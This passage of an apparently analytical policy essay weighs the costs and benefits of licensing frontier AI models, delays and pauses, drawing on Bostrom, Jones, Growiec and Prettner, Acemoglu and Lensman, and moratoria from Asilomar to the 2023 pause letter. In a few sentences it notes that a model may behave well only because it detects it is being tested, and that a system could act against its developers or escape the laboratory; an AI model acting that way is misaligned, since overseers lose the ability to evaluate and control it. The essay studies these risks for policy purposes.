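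Experience with drug approval is little guide to how well approval would work for frontier models. A reviewer can learn from a trial on a few thousand patients roughly what a drug will do to the next million, but an AI model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested, and users can combine it with other tools after release.

### Small companies and the firms that write the rules

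Most of the cost of a review is fixed. If tests, lawyers and secure facilities cost $20 million per model, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The small company may stop building frontier models or sell itself to the large one.

In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Thomas found that FDA regulation after 1962 sharply reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies but only modestly at the largest ones. The largest companies gained more in sales from the weaker competition than they lost through less productive research.

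The effect should be weaker for frontier developers, who already have a great deal of money. A $20 million review adds only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and the price of chips keeps out far more competitors than the review would. The effect is larger if the threshold is low enough to cover companies that adapt other people's models, or groups that give their models away and have no sales revenue to pay for a review.

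Large companies can also influence what the review demands. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In AI, the two most detailed American proposals come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Amodei promises substantial money to promote Anthropic's. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale to rate how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards, and has offered the government tests to apply across the industry. OpenAI's proposal would bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems and replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law.

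All of this is consistent with the companies simply knowing most about the problem. A firm can also benefit from a rule it never asked for. The drug industry fought hard against the bill that became the 1962 amendments, yet its largest members benefited from it. The danger is that a rule's details could protect the companies that wrote it even if the rule made nobody safer. For example, the standard tests might suit a model that runs on its owner's servers but be impossible to pass for one that users can download.

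Rivals can also use the review against each other. The report that led to Fable 5's withdrawal came from Amazon, a business partner, and nothing suggests that Amazon meant to remove the model from the market. But if one company's test can get another company's best product withdrawn for weeks, every developer has a reason to look for such results and send them to the federal government.

### Concentration and political misuse

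Lost competition and favouritism cost money, but they can also make a catastrophe more likely, which matters far more. The delay's $250 billion cost equals the expected loss from raising the probability of catastrophe by about one in 14,000, so any larger increase would do more harm than the delay.

| Backfire risk over ten years | p* for a 30-day review |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.15% |
| One in 100,000 | about 0.17% |
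| One in 10,000 | about 0.35% |
| One in 1,000 | about 2.1% |

At the AI experts' estimate of 0.4%, the review is worth having only if its risk of backfiring is below about one in 8,000. The case for licensing therefore depends on how plausible it is that licensing would backfire.

With fewer companies at the frontier, more of the economy would run on the same few models, and a hidden flaw in one of them would do more harm. Fewer people would also control the technology. But fewer companies might race less, and officials could watch them more closely, so it isn't clear whether concentration would increase or reduce the danger overall.

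A government could misuse its approval power for political ends. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that when a company needs only the government's approval to start earning revenue, the government can extract concessions, first on safety and later on what a model may output. Conner describes how an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president has invested.

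Politics may already have played a part in June. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the resulting system arbitrary, which makes favouritism hard to rule out. Conner accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but sees little reason to give this one the benefit of the doubt. OpenAI also had to wait, which is weak evidence against the theory that the government was targeting only Anthropic.

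Most such abuses would do far less damage than the reference loss. A 1% chance of abuses that cost the country $10 trillion has an expected cost of $100 billion, which would raise the required probability from 0.15% to about 0.2%. But Amodei also warns that powerful AI could let a government escape its legal limits through surveillance of every citizen and automated weapons that obey unlawful orders. If the permanent loss of democracy were a tenth as bad as the reference loss, a one in 1,000 chance of it would have the same expected loss as a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, and would raise the required probability to 0.35%.

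A release rule can also backfire by helping attackers, who can use older, stolen or foreign models while defenders wait for a better one. The consultancy RANE warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the American restrictions could give Chinese developers a victory. Most of that loss would be commercial, but safety would also suffer if the models that replaced American ones had weaker safeguards.

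These risks make testing without a veto look better. Suppose such testing also takes 30 days and removes 3% of the danger, because companies fix most of the problems that testers publish. It has no backfire risk, since the government can't withhold approval, and its required probability is about 0.25%. Suppose that with a veto, testing removes 5% of the danger but has a backfire risk of one in 10,000. The required probability for adding the veto is then 0.5%. A person who accepts the experts' 0.4% should prefer OpenAI's approach to Amodei's, though either would be better than nothing. If the legal protections that Amodei asks for halved the backfire risk, the required probability for adding the veto would fall to 0.25%, and the same person should want it.

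### Exemptions and deadlines

Supporters of licensing can reply that good drafting would avoid much of this cost. Both company proposals cover only the most capable models. OpenAI's proposal would also let developers release small updates without a new evaluation and would give reviewers a deadline.

Exempting small developers from licensing protects competition but leaves whatever danger they create unregulated. The 30-day licence with a backfire risk of one in 10,000 has a p* of 0.35%. Suppose an exemption cuts that backfire risk to three in 100,000. If small developers account for a tenth of the danger the licence could have removed, efficacy falls from 5% to 4.5% and p* falls to about 0.23%. If they account for half, efficacy falls to 2.5% and p* rises to about 0.41%, which makes the licence harder to justify than it was without the exemption.

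The most dangerous abilities now appear first in the largest companies' models, which is a reason to exempt smaller developers. The exemption gets worse over time as smaller developers catch up with what used to be the frontier. Foreign developers are in effect already exempt when they release a model abroad that anyone can download.

A deadline for the decision limits the delay, and in medicine this has worked fairly well. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which uses the money to hire reviewers and aims to decide within a set time. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe.

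Hurried decisions do seem to be worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. For medicines, approving many good drugs early can justify a few bad approvals. That trade is much less attractive if one bad approval could cause the reference loss.

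Cutting the review from 30 days to 14 reduces the cost of waiting by a little more than half. With no backfire risk, the shorter review is better as long as its efficacy stays above 2.3%. With a backfire risk of one in 10,000, that threshold rises to 3.9%, because a shorter wait does not reduce political misuse or lost competition.

The rule for what happens when a review misses its deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company may then release the model. If reviewers ran out of time on a fifth of the models, and those were no more dangerous than the others, efficacy would fall by a fifth. But the models that take longest to test are likely to be the newest and strangest, so the loss would probably be larger. A government could also quietly weaken the system by underfunding the testers. The opposite default, which blocks release until reviewers approve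 the model, lets officials stop a model without giving a reason.

Hiring more reviewers avoids this choice. In the illustration, each day of delay costs about $820 million a year. Fist and colleagues propose a minimum of $84 million a year for CAISI. If that money shortened the average review by one day without making it less thorough, the savings would be nearly ten times the spending.

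## Delaying superintelligence and forgoing its benefits

A 30-day review makes people wait a month for each new model, which is inconvenient and costs them money. Delaying superintelligence by a year or more could also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have cured what killed them, their deaths count among the harms of the delay.

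Each year 0.8% of the 340 million US residents die, which is 2.7 million people. At $10 million each, their deaths are a loss of $27 trillion, about a hundred times the ten-year cost of the 30-day review. But the $10 million figure hardly affects the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the delay, because the losses from delay and catastrophe are both deaths, so the value of a life cancels out. A year of ordinary deaths is 0.8% of the loss from extinction, so if the delay removes a tenth of the danger, the probability needed is about 8%, compared with 0.03% for the $10 billion research programme.

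### Bostrom's go/no-go test

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may die from the operation or while waiting for it.

His simplest model offers two choices, launching now or never. Let Y₀ be the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and Y₁ the life expectancy if the launch succeeds. If the launch kills everyone with probability p, people can expect (1 − p) × Y₁ more years on average. That is more than Y₀ whenever

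p < 1 − Y₀/Y₁

Bostrom sets Y₀ at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For Y₁, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching therefore raises average life expectancy if the probability of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

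This is the break-even rule with years of life in place of dollars. Never building superintelligence removes all the danger, so e is 1. The loss from a catastrophe is 1,400 years per person, and the forgone benefit is the extra 1,360 years.

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%, and if it added one year, about 2%. An average also doesn't show who benefits. If a tenth of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the cut-off based on the average would be 77%, but nine in ten people would risk death without gaining any extra years.

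### The test for a one-year delay

A government is more likely to consider a delay than a permanent ban, and a delay gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger. Let m be the share of people who die of ordinary causes during one year, and V the value of the life that awaits each survivor of a successful launch. Launching now is worth (1 − p) × V to each person on average. After a year's wait, a share 1 − m of them are still alive and the probability of catastrophe is down to p × (1 − e). The two choices are equally good when

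1 − p = (1 − m) × [1 − p × (1 − e)]

V appears on both sides and drops out. Solving for p gives p* = m / (m + e − m × e), and because m × e is tiny,

p* ≈ m / (m + e)

With m at 0.8%, the required probability of catastrophe is about 7% if the year removes 10% of the danger and about 45% if it removes 1%. Simply dividing m by e would give 8% and 80%, but this overstates the loss from waiting, because people who die during the delay lose a long life only if the launch would have gone well. The test leaves out the value of the waiting year, which is small next to 1,400 years.

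The first row of the table shows these results. The second row shows the results if superintelligence would postpone each death by only ten years. The average person would lose 40 years of life to extinction, so each death during the delay counts for a quarter as much as a death from extinction.

| What each person who dies during the delay loses | p* if e = 1% | p* if e = 10% | p* if e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
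| A long life in good health | about 45% | about 7% | about 1.6% |
| Ten years of life | about 17% | about 2% | about 0.4% |

A lag between the launch and the first cures wouldn't reduce these figures much. If the cures take ten years to arrive, delaying the launch by a year still delays them by a year.

Gan's model rests on the judgement that the equivalent of a twelve-month pause would lower a 75% risk to 40%. This implies an e of about 47%, which would make the required probability 1.7%. The median AI expert's forecast of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is above that but below the 7% needed if e is 10%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below both thresholds. Both forecasts allow for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century, so the same people's estimates of the risk if it is launched should be higher.

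The probability of catastrophe needed to justify a delay also differs greatly between individuals. If waiting a year removes 10% of the danger, a healthy 20-year-old gains from the wait whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.7%. For someone with a 5% chance of dying within the year, such as a person in their early eighties, the threshold is about 34%. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should wait less.

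A delay can also add danger. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, including development moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances abruptly when it ends. Suppose a year's delay removed 10% of the danger but added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. The probability needed to justify it would rise from 7% to about 17%. If the year removed only 1% of the danger, the delay would be justified only if catastrophe were certain without it.

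### How long to keep waiting

After one year of delay, the same test applies to the next. Waiting remains worthwhile until the danger has fallen to the required probability. Bostrom turns this into a formula for the best launch date:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The rate of safety progress, r, is −ln(1 − g) if the danger falls by a fraction g each year. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. The table applies the formula with his death rates, 2.5% for m₀ and 1 in 1,400 for m₁.

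| Probability of catastrophe today | Danger falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the danger falls by 90% a year, most of it is soon gone, and waiting longer adds little. At 1% a year, the deaths that occur during a wait outweigh the added safety unless the danger is above 69%. The best wait is longest when the initial danger is high and progress is slow but still useful.

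Discounting the future generally favors a longer wait before launch, because most of the centuries of life that a successful launch would add are far away and so count for less. But if life after the launch would also be much better, an impatient person wants it sooner, and discounting can favor a shorter wait.

Extra years may also be worth less the longer a person already expects to live. Ten more years mean more to someone who expects to live another 30 than to someone who expects another 1,390. Few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this with a mild form of risk aversion taken from health economics. A person with this risk aversion would wait longer. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a danger that falls 10% a year.

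| Assumptions | Best wait if the danger starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% annual discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also lose value | about 1 year | about 8 years |

The death rate matters more than any of these changes. The model's death rate is constant, so 40 years of remaining life implies a rate of 2.5% a year, about three times the true figure. Most people die in old age, so fewer will die in the next few years than in the model. With a rate of 0.8%, and every year of life counting equally, a danger that falls by a tenth each year has to reach about 7% before launch, instead of 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about 18 years, twice as long as in the model. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 18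 years, because the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged.

### A short pause late in development

The calculations so far assume that the danger falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists but before it is widely used, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Progress would soon slow as they ran out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year at first, then 25%, then 5%, and finally 2%.

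The one-year test shows why this favours a short pause. A three-month pause at the fastest rate would remove about 26% of the danger, and about 0.2% of people would die during it, so the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would be about 0.8%. A one-year pause at the slowest rate would need a probability of about 29%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up earlier development to reach the productive period sooner.

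The length of the pause can also depend on test results. In another version of the model, the initial danger is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time they cut the danger by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge will act on a bad result.

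The argument for a late pause depends on three assumptions. The first is the burst of safety progress, which is untested because nobody has yet had a superintelligent system to study. The second is that all of the danger from superintelligence comes at launch. If a system powerful enough to be worth studying could escape or cause harm while still in the laboratory, slowing down earlier would be safer. The third is that rivals won't overtake the developer that pauses.

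### What higher incomes are worth

A delay also forgoes economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for that growth. He estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times that person's annual consumption.

In his first model, each year that AI runs, it raises consumption by 10% but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to further income. They should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, which is the ratio of the 10% gain to the 1% risk.

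How long people should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and people should run the AI for 40 years. That makes them 55 times richer and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start in either case.

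In a second model, the only choice is between using AI permanently and never using it. Using it carries a one-time risk of extinction, and without it incomes grow at 2% a year. The table shows the highest probability of extinction that Jones finds worth accepting. "Infinite income" is a deliberately extreme case in which AI immediately gives everyone unlimited consumption.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
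|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The figures for infinite income are surprisingly low because welfare has a ceiling. With risk aversion of 2, and a year of life worth six times annual consumption, a person's welfare today is 6 on a scale where unlimited wealth gives 7. To move from 6 to 7, a person would accept up to a one in seven chance of death, or 14%. This cut-off halves to 7.1% because people would get richer even without AI.

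The value of longer lives has no such limit. Jones assumes that AI could cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. After discounting, the longer life is worth a third more, which by itself justifies a 25% risk.

The same model gives a much lower threshold for a one-year delay if AI only raises incomes. With 10% growth and risk aversion of 2, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the delay is about 1.6% if the delay removes 10% of the danger, and about 7% if it removes 1%. For a superintelligence that gives everyone a long life, the corresponding figures are 7% and 45%.

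Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to examine a six-month pause. Houlden assumes that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual chance of extinction, and that the pause lowers that chance to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does more harm than good, because it postpones the growth. It helps only when extra income loses value slowly and the pause is effective or the discount rate is low. The largest gain is about 3% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

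### Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides whether to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare, everyone dies at once. If not, the economy grows at 30% a year instead of 1.75%. With risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts the gamble only if the probability of extinction is below 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the detailed results and the summary give 0.28%.)

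The cut-off rises to 45% with risk aversion of 1 and falls to about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner advise caution in using the results, partly because a single parameter in their model sets both people's risk aversion and how they spread consumption over time. They conclude that the world should spend far more on safety research.

Their planner is so cautious mainly because the model assigns life an extremely high value relative to income. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With risk aversion of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so faster growth can add almost nothing. The implied value of a year of life is about 430 times annual consumption, whereas Jones uses six times. If the planner also used six and nothing else changed,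 the cut-off would be about 16%.

### Where the spread comes from

These estimates of the highest acceptable risk range from 0.001% to 97%, although all of them are for roughly the same choice, between building superintelligence now and never building it. The table starts from a published result and changes one assumption at a time. The third and fifth rows are illustrations calculated from the published models.

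| Starting point | Assumption changed | New cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, 0.28% | Risk aversion of 1 instead of 1.5 | 45% |
| Jones, 4.9% | AI also halves the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 0.28% | A year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, not 430 | 16% |
| Bostrom, 97% | People live 20 years longer, not 1,360 | 33% |
| Bostrom, 97% | 3% annual discount rate | 44% |

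Discounting changes the 97% so much because a year of life a century from now counts only a twentieth as much as a year today. After discounting, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years, and an ordinary one is worth 18.

The two extreme results are the least convincing. The 0.28% relies on a value of life far above what people's choices about small risks suggest, and the 97% gives a year in the distant future the same value as next year. Between these extremes, the acceptable risk depends mostly on whether superintelligence would lengthen lives or mainly raise incomes. Economists have good evidence that the value of extra income falls quickly as people get richer, so someone who expects only higher incomes should accept a risk of a few per cent at most. Expecting much longer lives can reasonably justify accepting tens of per cent, but this relies on medicine that doesn't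 exist yet.

### Objections to counting only people alive today

Much of the criticism of Bostrom's paper is about whose interests it leaves out. Counting future generations lowers the probability of catastrophe needed to justify a delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives while a year's wait would barely affect them. One online commenter tested a mild version in which people give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the danger starts at 50% and falls 10% a year, the best wait grows from about 9 years to about 20, and the danger at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

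Bostrom told commenters that he doesn't endorse the narrow view overall, but thinks it may be one part of a sensible moral outlook and that working out its consequences is useful. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. Critics answered that ignoring future people entirely is very different from giving them less weight, and that voters do care whether humanity survives.

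In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's disclaimer too convenient, because it lets the author make a memorable case for moving quickly while saying he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they publish on first, especially if the work might influence the people building AI. The paper does state that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison could easily miss that.

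Another objection starts from a footnote, according to which the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people killed. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would do as well in the go/no-go test as a 97% chance of extinction. A commenter called such a trade-off horrible and pointed out that extinction would be even worse, since it would leave no survivors to have children. Bostrom replied that the test shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to develop. Both of his points are fair, but they also mean that a high cut-off in this test is not enough to justify a launch.

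Several commenters thought the paper neglected other ways to live longer, such as ordinary medical research or preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. If other medicine could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would, m would fall to 0.4%. At an e of 10%, the required probability for a year's delay would then fall from about 7% to 4%. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer, but said that research on ageing has been slow and that very few people choose to have their brains preserved. He also models a sudden fall in the death rate but doesn't estimate how likely one is.

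The models give death a value of zero and leave out anything worse. A commenter worried that a few people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If servitude were as far below death in value as a good life is above it, a 10% chance of servitude would count as much as a 20% chance of extinction.

People may also not want what the models assume they want. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A majority that refused a 1% risk would in effect set the cut-off below 1%, however large the calculated gain in years of life.

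## Temporary moratoria, from recombinant DNA to the 2023 AI pause letter

A government that finds a permanent ban on stronger AI too expensive can stop development for a fixed period instead. Suppose a permanent halt would remove half of the danger and cost the United States $50 trillion in forgone benefits. Given the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the halt is justified if the probability of catastrophe is at least about 3%. For a six-month pause that costs $0.5 trillion and removes 5% of the danger, the threshold is only about 0.3%.

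In this illustration, the end date lowers the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause because it cuts the cost by 99% but the efficacy by only 90%. If a six-month pause removed only 0.5% of the danger, it would require the same 3% probability as the permanent halt. The case for a short pause therefore depends on what people can learn or build during it. The $0.5 trillion cost also excludes deaths. If the pause delayed superintelligence by six months, and superintelligence would have prevented ordinary deaths, the test in the previous section would require a probability of about 7%.

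### Two pauses in biology and one proposed for AI

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a modified bacterium could spread a new disease. The biochemist Paul Berg convened a group of scientists at MIT in April 1974. In a letter published in the journal *Science* that July, they asked their colleagues to stop such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards and researchers had procedures for containing them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that the research could resume under strict guidelines.

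The rules made at Asilomar matched precautions to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment. Most of the evidence came afterwards, from experiments done under those rules. Over the next twenty years researchers carried out millions of them without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium was still reasonable, because nobody knew this in 1974 and postponing experiments for seven months did little harm. Commercial development hardly stopped. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium.

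The second biological pause was longer and narrower. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause never covered research with private or foreign funding. The government halted 21 projects but later let 10 continue. Federal advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of this research was risky enough to need extra review. Funding resumed in December 2017, with a new panel to examine the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

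In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause, which never began, was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During it, the laboratories and outside experts were to develop shared safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter didn't specify what should happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

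| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | AI pause letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 months | 38 months | At least 6 months requested, none observed |
| Who had to stop | All researchers, voluntarily | Researchers with US federal funding | Anyone training a model stronger than GPT-4 |
| Exit condition | A conference and containment procedures | A new federal review policy | A minimum period, with no stated test for resuming |
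| What people learned | Which precautions suit which experiments | Only a small subset needs extra review | Nothing, because no pause took place |
| What followed | Research under guidelines | Case-by-case review, then a new suspension in 2025 | Companies kept training larger models |

Berg's letter had several advantages over the AI letter. Few laboratories could do the experiments, public agencies paid for most of them, and some of the people asking for the moratorium would have to stop work themselves. In 2023 the leading AI companies were competing for customers and investment, and each would have had to trust the others to stop.

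A pause in 2023 might also have reduced the danger very little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so for part of the six months the pause wouldn't have changed what OpenAI was doing. Safety researchers could have used the time to study GPT-4, but the systems that worry people most didn't exist yet, which is why Bostrom prefers a pause late in development.

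### Option value

Waiting can be worthwhile even when going ahead would bring a gain on average. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* established this independently in 1974. Nobody can restore a wild valley after building on it, so it can be better to wait, learn what the valley is worth, and then decide whether to build. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open option value.

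Suppose a new technology would bring $1 trillion of benefits a year for two years. There is a 20% chance that it also does $4 trillion of damage a year, and scientists will know by the end of the first year whether it does. Nobody can withdraw the technology once people have adopted it.

Adopting it immediately is worth $0.4 trillion on average over both years, because each year brings $1 trillion minus 20% of $4 trillion, or $0.2 trillion. Waiting a year and adopting the technology only if it turns out to be safe is worth $0.8 trillion on average, because there is an 80% chance of gaining $1 trillion in the second year. Waiting is therefore better, even though immediate adoption is also profitable on average.

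This result holds only if the harm is irreversible and more information is coming. If no information is coming, people who wait a year will still have to adopt the technology blindly, and they get $0.2 trillion instead of the $0.4 trillion from adopting it now. If information is coming but people can withdraw the technology, adopting it now and dropping it if it proves harmful is better than waiting, because it is worth $0.2 trillion in the first year and $0.8 trillion in the second.

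If both conditions hold, waiting is better whenever the probability of harm is above about 14%. If either is missing, the threshold is 25%. Option value therefore lowers the probability needed to justify a pause, but only if people will know more when the pause ends.

### How fast to adopt AI while learning about it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology such as AI. The technology improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster, after which some industries can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where misuse would do the least damage.

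In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times their output. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the distant future is more valuable.

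Adoption is slow partly because the model assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which doesn't fit AI well. Early adopters therefore gain almost nothing, and with growth of 2.6%, no industry adopts the technology for about 18 years. If it were 50% better from the start, about 12% of industries would adopt it immediately under the same equations.

The example also suggests that waiting through a six-month pause would teach us very little. Six months without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous from 20% to 19.6%, and ten years lowers it to about 13%. If a short pause is meant for learning, it has to produce information much faster, through experiments or tests designed for the purpose.

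Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) argues that if regulators instead learn about harms only when people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the learning, and it can be better to speed adoption up than to wait.

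The next table applies both kinds of learning to the two-year example. Where people learn only through use, the chance of discovering harm in the first year equals the share of full adoption, an assumption taken from Gans.

| How people learn about harm | Can they withdraw the technology? | Adopt fully at once if the probability of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | No | 14% |
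| Time alone reveals it | Yes | 25% |
| Nothing reveals it | Either | 25% |
| Only use reveals it | Yes | 40% |
| Only use reveals it | No | 14%, with partial adoption up to about 29% |

At 40%, first-year use loses money on average, but it shows whether the technology is worth keeping in the second year. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where the derivation requires a plus, and would give 67%.) If people can't withdraw the technology, Gans finds that partial adoption can be best. At a 20% probability of harm, adopting at two-thirds of full scale is worth $0.47 trillion in the example, compared with $0.4 trillion for full adoption and $0.2 trillion for waiting.

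Gans's argument for learning through use is convincing for harms that depend on human behaviour. Researchers can't find out in a laboratory how chatbots change the way students learn over several years, or what a new algorithm does to social media once everyone uses it. The argument is much weaker for extinction, because it relies on people noticing the damage and then responding. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. When the first clear evidence of a danger might be the catastrophe itself, people may have no chance to respond to what they learn.

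Controlled use can provide some of the same information with less exposure. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while it is still possible to limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar two-stage rule: a regulator decides whether a system needs a restricted trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. Under Asilomar's guidelines, biologists similarly learned that gene splicing was safe by doing it under containment, and the moratorium mainly helped by getting the containment in place first.

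### State risk and step risk

A pause affects two kinds of risk differently, which Bostrom distinguished in a 2014 book. State risk builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the example of asteroid strikes, since each further year without a defence brings another chance of being hit. Step risk comes from a particular advance, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and doesn't grow the longer people wait beforehand.

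AI development involves both state risk and step risk. State risk comes from models already in use, which may act against their developers' intentions or help someone build a weapon, and it accumulates with every month of use. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, which may have abilities nobody expected. As Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

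If developers later take the same steps in the same way, the pause only postpones the risk from those steps. Its efficacy then depends entirely on what people do during the pause, such as developing better tests, securing model weights or passing laws. The 5% efficacy in the opening illustration is therefore an assumption about what six months of safety work would achieve. It could be close to zero if companies spent those months planning their next training run.

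### When slowing down fails to reduce total risk

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that slower technological progress often fails to make the world safer even in the long run. If some existing technology is already dangerous, stopping progress leaves that danger in place and may delay a remedy, though many models treat stopping as perfectly safe. They conclude that the rate of progress that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster progress makes people richer and safer.

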